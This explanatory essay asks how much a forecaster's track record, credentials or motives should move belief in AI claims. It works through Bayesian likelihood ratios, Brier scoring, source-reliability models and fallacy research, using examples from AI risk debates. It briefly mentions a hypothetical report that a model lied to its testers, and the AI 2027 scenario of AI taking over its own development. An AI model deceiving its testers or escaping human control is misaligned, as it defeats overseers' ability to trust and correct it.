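# When a forecaster's track record should change belief in claims about AI

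## What is a track record, and why could it be evidence?

A track record is the set of a forecaster's earlier predictions whose outcomes are now known, including the wrong ones. People turn to track records when they can't check a claim themselves. They often can't check claims about artificial intelligence (AI) because the evidence is technical, some of it is held inside companies, and the people who understand it best disagree.

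Suppose a reader in the summer of 2022 wants to know whether an AI system will reach gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the strongest school-age mathematicians. One person puts the chance at about 2%, another at about 9%. Both have reasons based on training methods and benchmark trends that the reader cannot assess. But the reader knows that the first person has spent years answering forecasting questions and has done better at it than almost everyone else. Should that record make the reader trust the 2% estimate more?

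These odds come from a real contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions more accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants with proven forecasting records gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, while subject specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On this question the people with the better record were further from the truth, though neither group came close. This one result doesn't show that the reader was wrong to look at the record, just as one wet afternoon after a 20% forecast of rain doesn't show that the forecaster is bad at the job.

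### The rule against looking at the speaker

Logic teachers have long advised ignoring who is talking and judging an argument by its premises and the steps from them to the conclusion. Rejecting a view because of some fault in the person who holds it is the *ad hominem* fallacy. Accepting a view on the word of someone with no relevant authority is the *ad verecundiam* fallacy, the bad kind of appeal to authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates the first with a hunter named Thompson, whose opponent rejects her plan for the wetlands because she was once arrested for hunting without a license, even though the plan may be very good.

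The rule is old. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole warned readers of their textbook, the *Port-Royal Logic*, against believing people because they were old, nobly born or graceful in speech. That same year the Royal Society, the English scientific academy, adopted the motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it". John Locke, one of its early Fellows, later described how people shame opponents into silence by citing eminent people.

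But these writers were objecting to trust based on noble birth and courtly manners, which have almost nothing to do with whether a claim about nature is true. Their objections don't apply to someone who has made two hundred public predictions and got most of them right. The Royal Society itself gathered information by letter from correspondents, so it must have taken their word for a good deal.

Other people break the rule daily too, for example by accepting a weather forecast without asking for the pressure charts. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that medical advice from a doctor deserves different treatment from the same advice on an anonymous blog. Thompson's critics, however, could read her plan. A listener who can follow an argument from start to finish has something to inspect besides the speaker, but one who cannot follow it, or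 never hears it, knows only that this person made the claim. That fact is evidence if the person is more likely to make the claim when it is true than when it is false.

### How far one statement should move belief

Probability theory has an exact rule for this, Bayes' rule, and the easiest form of it uses odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

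posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader gives some AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving next year, and then a forecaster says that it will arrive. In the past, this forecaster predicted 60 of every 100 milestones that arrived on time and 15 of every 100 that did not. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. Multiplying the reader's original odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives odds of 1 to 1, so the reader should now think the chance is 50%.

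An enthusiast might have said "yes" to 90 of every 100 milestones that arrived and to 75 of every 100 that did not. The enthusiast foresaw more of the real advances than the first forecaster and could list many impressive hits. But the likelihood ratio for a "yes" is only 90/75, or 1.2, which moves the reader from 20% to about 23%. A habitual skeptic's "no" is weak evidence for the same reason. If the skeptic said "no" to 95 of every 100 milestones that did not arrive, but also to 75 of every 100 that did, a "no" moves the reader from 20% down to about 16%. In all three cases, the ratio can't be calculated from the hits alone, so the definition of a track record has to include the misses.

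A ratio of exactly 1 should not change anyone's belief. A ratio below 1 is also useful because, as Hahn and colleagues note, a known liar's assertion is a reason to believe the opposite. The ratio is much harder to estimate when a speaker is only partly reliable and there is no tidy table of past answers.

Strong evidence can also leave an unlikely claim unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of an American picked at random, who had a 0.9% chance of dying in 2000. People aged 75 or over made up 57% of those who died and under 6% of those who lived, so learning that the person was that old multiplies the odds of death by about ten, but the chance is still only 8%. Similarly, two readers can agree on how good a forecaster is and still differ on how likely the forecaster's claim is, because they held different beliefs about it beforehand.

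### Scoring a probability

Careful forecasters usually give probabilities rather than a "yes" or "no", and probabilities are hard to grade. If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, it isn't obvious whether the forecast was a mistake.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score that most forecasting contests still build on. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that under older schemes a forecaster could do well by "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of saying what he thought the weather would do. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

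| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also removes the incentive to report a probability other than the one the forecaster believes. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Either claiming certainty or reporting 60% would worsen the expected score to 0.20.

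Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so anyone with a worse average would have done better to do that. The staff of Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, add a second baseline: someone who picks probabilities at random will average about 0.33. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% scored 0.95 and one of 8.6% scored 0.84. Both scores are very bad, but they come from a single question.

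Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked a series of 85 rain forecasts this way. When the stated chance of rain was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is consistent with the forecasts. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones, but the high probabilities were badly overconfident, and Brier advised adjusting them.

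The opposite failing, being well calibrated but unable to tell cases apart, is easier to miss. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Someone who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing which occasions would be wet. On the modern scale, which halves Brier's original numbers, that person would have scored 0.21. The real forecasts scored a little under 0.10 because their probabilities were high on the wet occasions and low on the dry ones.

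If one in ten of the milestones that AI companies promise arrives on schedule, a commentator who gives every promise a 10% chance will be well calibrated for years but won't help anyone decide which promises to believe. A more useful forecaster gives some promises a 5% chance and others 90%, and is well calibrated at both levels.

Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect an average of 0.09 on questions where the true chance is 10%, 0.21 where it is 30%, and 0.25 on coin flips. An average of 0.20 may therefore be very good on hard questions or poor on easy ones. Two people can be compared fairly only on the same questions, which rules out many informal claims of forecasting skill, since pundits choose their own questions.

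### Records, credentials and reputations

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would come next. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how he puzzled over what the word "expert" could mean in such a case. When two equally distinguished people contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and their credentials don't help us find out which.

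A credential is evidence that someone studied a subject and satisfied examiners or employers. People who know a field usually make fewer silly mistakes about it, but a doctorate isn't awarded for accurate predictions. Fame is even weaker evidence of accuracy, because a person who makes forty bold predictions and gets three right can become famous for the three. General reputation, meaning what other people say about someone's reliability, sometimes rests on a track record and sometimes only on what others have said before. Unlike all three, a track record includes the total number of predictions, so it shows how often the person was right.

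The 2022 tournament included both people with track records and people with credentials. Its superforecasters had a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within a couple of years, but may have known little about machine learning. Its domain experts had specialist knowledge of a subject such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics, but may never have had a prediction scored. The organizers sorted applicants by credentials. According to a footnote in the full report, which a commenter quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, two analysts looked at publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

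AI forecasters are now the clearest case of a track record without credentials. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. In a Metaculus contest that Wilson (2026) describes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, however, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI programs, though by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it. These programs have no degrees or distinguished careers, so any trust a reader gives their forecasts has to come from their scores.

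The Metaculus staff grouped AI questions about hardware, company strategy, new laws, export bans and the popularity of research fields, and warned that a good record across the set does not guarantee accuracy on any one question. Someone who forecasts export bans well may have no special insight into what the next model will do. Deciding which past questions are similar enough to count is a matter of judgment, and the staff called it an open problem.

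### Which claims about AI can earn a score

People make at least three kinds of claim about AI, and a record builds up at very different speeds for each.

Some claims are about what AI systems can do now, for instance that a particular model solves Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Anyone with access to the model can test the claim and may have an answer within days. People will argue about whether the test was fair, but someone who repeatedly says AI can't do things it has recently done will still accumulate errors quickly, as will someone who repeatedly announces abilities that outsiders test for and don't find.

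Near-term questions have a clear test and resolve within a few years. Many of the tournament's questions were of this sort, such as the best score AI would reach by a certain date on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. To ask whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) would exist by 2030, the organizers asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that it did. Bostrom may be mistaken, but his answer gives a clear way to score the forecasts. Scores on near-term questions still come in slowly. By mid-2025, three years after the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the next large batch is due in 2030.

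Long-run risk claims give a probability for an event that is decades away or can happen only once. In the same tournament, the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the difficulty with such claims as "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

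Waiting until 2100 would not help much, because the forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and survival would barely favor either forecaster. The person who said 1% gave survival a 99% chance and the person who said 6% gave it a 94% chance, a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. Their Brier scores would be 0.0001 and 0.0036, which are both very good.

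## How far should a speaker's reliability move belief?

A likelihood ratio is easy to work out for a forecaster with hundreds of scored predictions. Most people who make claims about AI have no such record, and listeners have only a rough sense of how far to trust them. Suppose a listener feels that a certain engineer is right about AI nine times in ten. The right confidence in one of the engineer's claims still depends on how likely the claim was beforehand and on what the engineer tends to say when mistaken, so it could be 16% or 99% rather than 90%.

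### Turning trust into a likelihood ratio

In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model of this problem. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes the model and compares it with a rival. The listener assumes that a source is either reliable or unreliable but doesn't know which. With probability r the source is reliable, and asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. Otherwise the source is unreliable, and asserts the claim with probability a whether or not it is true.

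A source can therefore assert a true claim in two ways, by being reliable or by being unreliable and happening to say the right thing. It can assert a false claim only by being unreliable. The probabilities are:

- if the claim is true, the source asserts it with probability r + (1 − r)a
- if the claim is false, the source asserts it with probability (1 − r)a

The likelihood ratio is the top line divided by the bottom line:

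likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

Suppose the listener gives the claim a 10% chance and a is 0.5, so an unreliable source is as likely to say "yes" as "no". If r is 0.5, the ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 1 to 3, or 25%. If r is 0.9, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the odds become 19 to 9, or about 68%.

| r | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% | Belief, starting from 1% |
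|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 25% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 68% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 96% | 67% |

Merdes and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't answer at random. The coin represents the listener's ignorance of why a mistaken speaker gives one answer rather than another.

In the last column, a claim is still only 16% likely to be true after a very good source, with an r of 0.9, asserts it. This is because false claims outnumber true ones so heavily at the start that even a small error rate produces more wrong assertions than correct ones. Suppose the engineer gives a verdict on 1,000 claims, each with a 1% chance of being true. About 10 are true, and the engineer asserts nearly all of them. The other 990 are false, and the engineer asserts 5% of them, or about 50. So only 9 or 10 of the engineer's roughly 59 assertions are correct.

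A source needs an r above 0.98 to make a claim with a 1% prior probability more likely than not, and above 0.998 if the prior is 0.1%. Very few people deserve that much trust about the future of AI. Still, moving from 1% to 16% on someone's word is a large change, and if the claim is about a catastrophe, 16% is more than enough to act on.

A low prior doesn't always count heavily against a report, though. Suppose a newspaper with an r of 0.9 prints the winning number of a lottery with a million tickets. That number had a one in a million chance of winning. But the paper errs only one time in ten, and an error would land on this particular number only about one time in a million, so a is about one in ten million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about nine million, and readers should be about 90% confident in the report. *Low prior probability and witness reliability* points out that if low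 priors always counted against the witness, merely trying to report a fair lottery would damage a witness's credibility.

The listener has to ask how likely an unreliable speaker would be to make this particular claim. For dramatic claims about AI, the chance is fairly high. A commentator who wants attention and knows nothing is quite likely to announce that AI will soon take over the world, or that the whole industry is a fraud, but is unlikely to name, by luck, the month in which a model will pass a particular test.

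This also explains why an implausible report from several independent witnesses sometimes earns more confidence than a plausible one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) analyze this effect in *Testimony*, where people find a story "too odd not to be true". Suppose two strangers, each with an r of 0.5, separately name the same culprit. If there were two equally likely suspects, the listener should be 90% confident that the strangers are right. If there were a hundred, the listener should be 99% confident, because two people guessing would almost never pick the same name.

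Agreement among strangers counts for less when they have influenced each other. People who warn about AI read the same essays and go to the same conferences, and so do people who dismiss the warnings. Agreement among ten people in either group may be worth little more than the opinion of one or two.

### Would the speaker have said it anyway?

Two rates are often easier to think about than the coin. A speaker's hit rate is how often they assert a claim of some kind when it is true, and their false-alarm rate is how often they assert it when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and r is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The forecaster in the earlier example, with rates of 60% and 15%, has an r of 0.45.

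Two people can have the same r and still deserve different reactions when they say the same thing. Imagine a habitual warner and a habitual skeptic who each have an r of 0.5. The warner, when unreliable, sounds the alarm 90% of the time, and the skeptic does so only 10% of the time. The warner therefore sounds the alarm about 95% of real dangers and 45% of imaginary ones. The skeptic does so about 55% of real dangers and 5% of imaginary ones. A listener who starts out thinking that a danger has a 10% chance of being real should respond like this:

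| What the speaker says | Habitual warner | Habitual skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| "This danger is real" | 19% | 55% |
| "This danger is not real" | 1% | 5% |

The skeptic and the warner are equally well informed, but an alarm from the skeptic should change belief far more, because the skeptic rarely raises one. For the same reason, reassurance should change belief more when it comes from the warner.

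In the extreme case, a forecaster who warns of disaster every time has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. The ratio of the two is 1, so the warning should not change the listener's belief.

A warning from someone whose warnings carry no information shouldn't lower belief any more than it should raise it. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers were right to learn nothing from the boy's last cry, but it gave them no reason to think a wolf less likely than on any other night. Listeners often make this mistake about AI when they conclude that the danger is unreal because somebody who warned of it has been wrong before. They may have a separate reason to lower their belief if the warner named a date and nothing had happened by then. In that case their evidence is that nothing happened, which would count just as much if nobody had predicted anything.

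In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, saying that both it and Coxon's former employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, called all this the "latest round of AI doomsaying". Only individual speakers have false-alarm rates, but a reader who accepts that description will treat the warnings as another false alarm from the same person. Coxon, who took a job at Anthropic and later resigned in protest, had presumably not been saying this all along.

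The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, has the same problem. Its entries include the 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did not beat the champion until 1997. Another founder, Marvin Minsky, said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years off. The site has categories for falsified and open predictions but none for predictions that came true, so someone who was right fifty times and wrong five times would appear there as five failures. The entries are a good reason to be careful with confident pioneers, but they can't be used to calculate a hit rate, and Minsky's errors aren't evidence about how often Coxon or Hubinger is wrong.

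The same reasoning applies to someone who constantly dismisses AI progress. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) describes having long believed analysts such as Ed Zitron, who, by Bregman's account, kept predicting that AI wouldn't get any better. If an analyst would have said this whatever the models were doing, each repetition had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have reassured listeners. Bregman, a historian, has since started warning about AI, and a warning from a former dismisser is stronger evidence than one from a lifelong alarmist. But his warning rests on what the experts he now believes have said, so it adds little for readers who already know those experts' views.

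A speaker who changes a forecast is at least not always giving the same warning. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development by 2027 and may go on to kill everyone. Its forecasters later decided that progress was slower than they had expected. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, they moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to 2034. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated the delay as proof that the scenario had been a fantasy.

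Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's estimate of when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group expected AI to be able to match a lab's own researchers in 2027.

A group that gave the same alarm whatever happened would never have announced a delay. Critics who treat every revision as an admission of error give forecasters a reason to stop revising, which would make their statements less informative. But a forecaster can respond to all the news and still be wrong each time, so the revisions show only that the group's dates depend on something, and whether those dates are accurate will be determined by what happens.

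### Strong evidence from a doubtful source

So far the speaker has only asserted a claim, but speakers also report evidence. Merdes and colleagues use the example of a doctor, who may tell a patient that he has a disease or report that a blood test found a raised marker for it. Similarly, someone at an AI company may say that AI will escape human control or report that a model lied to its testers last week. When a speaker reports evidence, the listener has to consider both how strongly it supports the claim and whether the speaker is reporting it faithfully.

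Hahn and colleagues extended the model to cover this, and showed that doubt about a source limits how far its report can raise belief. Suppose a listener starts at 50% and gives the source an r of 0.6. If the reported evidence favors the claim by 4 to 1, a fully reliable source would raise the listener's belief to 80%, and this one raises it to 68%. If the evidence favors the claim by 99 to 1, the figures are 99% and 79%. No evidence from this source, however strong, can raise the listener's belief past 80%. This is because there is a 40% chance that the source is unreliable, and an unreliable source has a 50% chance of giving the report even if the claim is false. Stronger reported evidence doesn't reduce the resulting 20% chance of a false report.

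Once an anonymous insider's story would be decisive if true, making it more sensational won't make it more persuasive. The insider can persuade people further only by giving them reasons to trust the report.

Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people reason this way. In one, 97 teenage students from three schools in South Wales read short dialogues in which one character tried to convince another that, for example, a new drug was safe. The speaker cited either one or fifty experiments that had found no side effects, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "excitingnews". Other dialogues were about a genetically modified crop, the release date of a games console and whether a shop had a certain dress. Each student rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced the listener should be.

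Students in Hahn and colleagues' study gave higher ratings when there was more evidence and when the source was better. Fifty experiments raised ratings more when the report came from *Science*. If people simply added a bonus for a good source, the extra experiments would have made the same difference whatever the source. The model predicts the larger effect for *Science* because r multiplies the strength of the evidence.

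The other experiment measured people's own beliefs. 120 undergraduates at Cardiff University read a slogan for an energy drink called FIZZ and rated, from 0 to 10, how sure they were that it would give them energy. Then they each read one of three messages and rated it again. The strong message cited ingredients and scientific tests, the weaker one quoted enthusiastic athletes, and the weakest talked about the bubbles and the name. Half the students thought the message was from a consumer watchdog, and half thought it was from a junk email.

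The source made a clear difference only to the message with the athletes, which moved people further when it came from the watchdog. The scientific message was about equally convincing from either source, and the weak one wasn't much more convincing from the watchdog. Even the strong message from the watchdog brought average belief to only 7.6 out of 10, which would fit a ceiling, but people may also just avoid the ends of a scale, as Hahn and colleagues note. With 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small differences.

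In a larger, later study, *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, Madsen and Wong (2023) tested whether people use the source mainly as a shortcut when they aren't thinking hard, as an influential theory of persuasion holds. They recruited 260 people online and showed them stories in which a man advised a woman on a purchase, an investment or a bet. They varied how much she knew and cared, how good his argument was, and how honest and expert he was.

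Participants considered both the strength of the argument and the man's reliability, whether or not the woman was described as thinking hard. The man's reliability mattered more. Belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.44 between the good and bad sources and by 0.13 between strong and weak arguments. After hearing from the unreliable man, people believed the claim less than the 50% Madsen and Wong assumed they had started with. That can't happen in the model with the coin, in which a useless source doesn't change belief. But some of these men meant to deceive, and a known liar's word counts against a claim. Merdes and colleagues also discuss a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson that allows for liars.

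### When is it fair to bring up the speaker?

The two rates also give a test for appeals to authority and personal attacks. A fact about a speaker, however flattering or disgraceful, matters only if it changes how often that speaker would make the claim when it is true or how often they would make it when it is false.

*Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) compares two attacks on a speaker. In one, someone urges a friend to invest in her company, and a third person points out that she is a sociopath. In the other, a doctor advises a patient to stop smoking, and someone points out that the doctor smokes. Most people think the first remark is fair and the second is silly.

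Oaksford and Hahn explain the difference partly by what the listener already knew. They suppose the investor starts at 50%, full trust in the adviser would raise this to 99.5%, and the attack cuts r to 0.5. The investor should then fall to 75%. The smoker already had good reason to think stopping was wise, so he starts at 80%. Even if the attack damages the doctor's reliability just as badly, he only falls from 99.9% to 92%. Also, a doctor would give the same advice whether or not she smoked, so it is hard to see why the attack should change either of her rates.

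Even a completely successful attack on a speaker only cancels the testimony. If r falls to zero, the listener goes back to the prior, which for the smoker is 80%. Somebody who concludes that smoking must be harmless because the doctor is a hypocrite wrongly treats the attack as evidence against the claim. Someone who concludes that AI is safe because a prominent AI warner is vain, or has been badly wrong about something else, makes the same mistake.

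People often attack AI warners by describing their motives. The summary of Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, contains this line about the extinction story: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." The accusation is relevant because someone who profits from alarm might raise it even when there is no danger, which would increase their false-alarm rate. But suppose the accusation is right and every warner, when unreliable, warns every time. Then a is 1, and with an r of 0.5 the ratio is still 2, enough to raise a 10% belief to 18%. To get the ratio down to 1, the critic has to show that the warners never respond to the truth, which is much harder than showing that they have something to sell. The critic should also examine the motives of people offering reassurance.

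Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, finds it very odd that safety researchers can give human extinction a substantial probability in calm, clinical prose and then go back to work at an AI company. Protesters who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates at least seem to mean it. Wennerberg doesn't judge whether the predictions are true, and is willing to assume that the researchers believe them.

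Tone is some evidence of whether a person believes what they are saying, but poor evidence of whether they are correct, since a calm researcher and a frantic protester could both be right or both be wrong. Psychologists separate a source's trustworthiness, meaning they won't deliberately mislead anyone, from expertise, meaning they know the subject. A protester's arrest is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person with no way of knowing whether a claim is true is no more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false.

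Appeals to authority need the same test. Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that we should not dismiss people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the idea seriously. A forecasting record is direct evidence of a person's two rates, at least on questions like those they have answered. Being a pioneer is weaker evidence, since Simon and Minsky were pioneers and their AI forecasts were too optimistic. The two together support Williams's modest conclusion, because charlatans would be unlikely to convince so many people who have often been right.

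Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, notes that argumentation theorists are starting to accept that attacks on the person are often legitimate. Some explain this by the arguer's virtues and vices, but Bondy thinks the ordinary idea of following the evidence is enough to explain it.

### The rules of fair discussion

The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst propose a different test from relevance. Their approach, pragma-dialectics, treats an argument as a cooperative attempt to settle a disagreement, and a fallacy as a move that breaks the rules of such a discussion. One rule, the freedom rule, forbids people to stop each other from putting forward a view or questioning one. If a doctor says that smoking is harmful and the listener replies that the doctor smokes, the discussion ends before anyone has looked at the doctor's reasons.

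The rule allows talk about the speaker at some stages of a discussion but not others. If a man defends his view of smoking by saying that his doctor told him so, he has relied on the doctor's authority, and the other person may question it. Likewise, a critic may challenge Hubinger's judgment once somebody has used his 10% figure as a reason to worry, but may not use Hubinger's employer as an excuse to stop him from giving his reasons.

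Oaksford and Hahn report that participants in experiments by van Eemeren and colleagues found personal attacks that broke the freedom rule less reasonable than a comparison case that didn't. Participants judged direct abuse most harshly, then accusations of a hidden interest, then accusations of hypocrisy. They were stricter about scientific discussions than about arguments at home or in politics.

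Oaksford and Hahn reply that a move in a discussion can be unreasonable as conduct and still give the listener a good reason to change their mind. They compare two attacks on a politician who moralizes about family life: that he was once seen arguing with his wife, and that he cheats on her. Both could come at the same stage of the same discussion and break the same rule, but the second is much more damaging. The rule can't explain that difference, so it must come from the content of the attacks.

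Oaksford and Hahn asked 32 psychology students how convinced a character in a dialogue should be of a claim, such as that Ford cars drive better than others. The students rated this for the character's opening position and again after the character heard an attack on the person behind the claim. Average belief fell from 50% to 37% after the attack. Attacks that broke the freedom rule lowered belief about as much as a comparison case that didn't break it, in which a scientist vouched for her own honesty and the other speaker revealed that she had twice tampered with her results.

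The experiment is too small to show that breaking the rule makes no difference. Direct abuse lowered belief slightly less than the other attacks. Oaksford and Hahn report that their model accounts for 96% of the variation in the average ratings, but there were only eight averages and they chose four of the model's numbers to fit them, so the match is less impressive than it sounds.

*Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* (Bhatia and Oaksford, 2015) considers a case where the rules of argument have legal force. A judge may tell jurors to ignore evidence of a witness's bad character because the lawyer should not have raised it. If people treated a forbidden attack as a fallacy, it would not change their beliefs. Bhatia and Oaksford measured changes in belief in a version of van Eemeren's experiment and found that people were extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant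 to the truth of the claim. They concluded that jurors probably can't suppress this sensitivity, although the experiment tested everyday arguments, not courtroom ones.

The rules still serve a purpose. Hahn and colleagues agree that silencing an opponent is bad manners and also hinders the search for truth, because the strongest argument might go unheard. A court can have good reasons to exclude relevant evidence, and a moderator can have good reasons to forbid even informative personal attacks. Listeners can follow such rules while a speaker is talking and still use the two rates to decide how much weight to give the speaker's word. Someone who knows that an AI executive has a stake in the answer can discount the executive's bare assertion but still let the executive finish explaining, since the explanation may contain something the listener can check.

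## Does the record still count once you have heard the argument?

A listener who lets the AI executive finish has both the explanation and the executive's record to go on. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, argued that the explanation should replace the record almost entirely. He wrote that "argument screens off authority," meaning that once you know how good an argument is, learning who made it no longer changes how likely the claim is. This is correct for a listener who sees the whole argument and judges it without error, but people who hear claims about AI are rarely in that position.

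### Four speakers and a sprinkler

Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons. A listener might reasonably give the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. Then David and Ernie each make a surprising statement about physics and explain it as well as they can. David gives a detailed argument with references, while Ernie's argument requires several leaps of faith. The listener again settles on 90% for David's statement and 10% for Ernie's.

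Learning more affects the two pairs differently. If the geologist and the boy both give full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, the geologist's lead nearly disappears. But if David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, David stays far ahead, whether they are both physicists or both clowns.

Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler. It runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance of a slippery sidewalk. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should think 90%, and learning that it is night should not change that estimate, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

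Expert opinion, on this account, is like the night. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts come across them and believe the claim. A listener who knows only what the experts believe can infer that good arguments probably exist. A listener who has the arguments doesn't need the inference. In symbols:

P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument)

The equation holds only if the speaker's standing bears on the claim solely through the quality of the argument, and the listener sees that quality in full. The first condition would fail in the sprinkler example if sidewalks also iced over at night, because knowing the time would then help even someone watching the sprinkler judge whether the sidewalk was slippery.

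Yudkowsky also advises people to "hug the query", meaning to look for evidence as close to the question as possible. When the Wright brothers said their plane would fly, a comparison of reputations would have favored the physicist Lord Kelvin, who had no faith in such machines. Anyone who could follow the brothers' calculations had less reason to care about reputations, and anyone who watched the plane fly didn't need the calculations either. For a claim about what an AI model can do today, the closest evidence comes from running the model. For a forecast, the argument is usually the closest evidence a listener can get.

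### A listener who makes mistakes

Suppose an argument about AI is as likely to be sound as not, where "sound" means that its premises are true and its conclusion follows. Suppose also that 80% of sound arguments seem sound to a non-specialist listener, but so do 40% of unsound ones. If this argument seems sound to the listener, the likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so the listener should be 67% confident that it is.

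Now a forecaster who has studied the same argument endorses it. This forecaster endorses 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones, so the endorsement triples the listener's odds that the argument is sound, from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1, or 86%. The odds also reach 6 to 1 if the forecaster made the argument and three in four of their past arguments turned out to be sound. In that case the listener starts at 3 to 1, and the odds double because the argument seems sound.

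The same forecaster matters more to some listeners than to others:

| Sound arguments that seem sound | Unsound arguments that seem sound | Confidence after hearing the argument | If the forecaster endorses it | If the forecaster rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 75% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 86% | 22% |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 97% | 58% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 99.7% | 93% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

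In the top row, the listener can't tell good arguments from bad and learns only from the forecaster. The bottom row is Yudkowsky's case, in which the forecaster adds nothing. In the rows between, the effect of an endorsement falls from 25 percentage points to less than one as the listener's judgment improves.

A rejection is different, because even the listener in the third row, a very good judge, should drop from 90% to 58% on learning that this forecaster examined the argument and rejected it. Following an argument and finding it convincing is therefore a weak reason to ignore a good forecaster who also followed it and disagreed.

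These figures assume that the listener and the forecaster make mistakes independently. If the same unsound arguments tend to fool both, the endorsement is weaker evidence. Suppose the forecaster still endorses 30% of unsound arguments overall, but 60% of those that seem sound to the listener. The endorsement then has a ratio of only 90/60, and the confidence of the listener in the second row rises to 75% instead of 86%.

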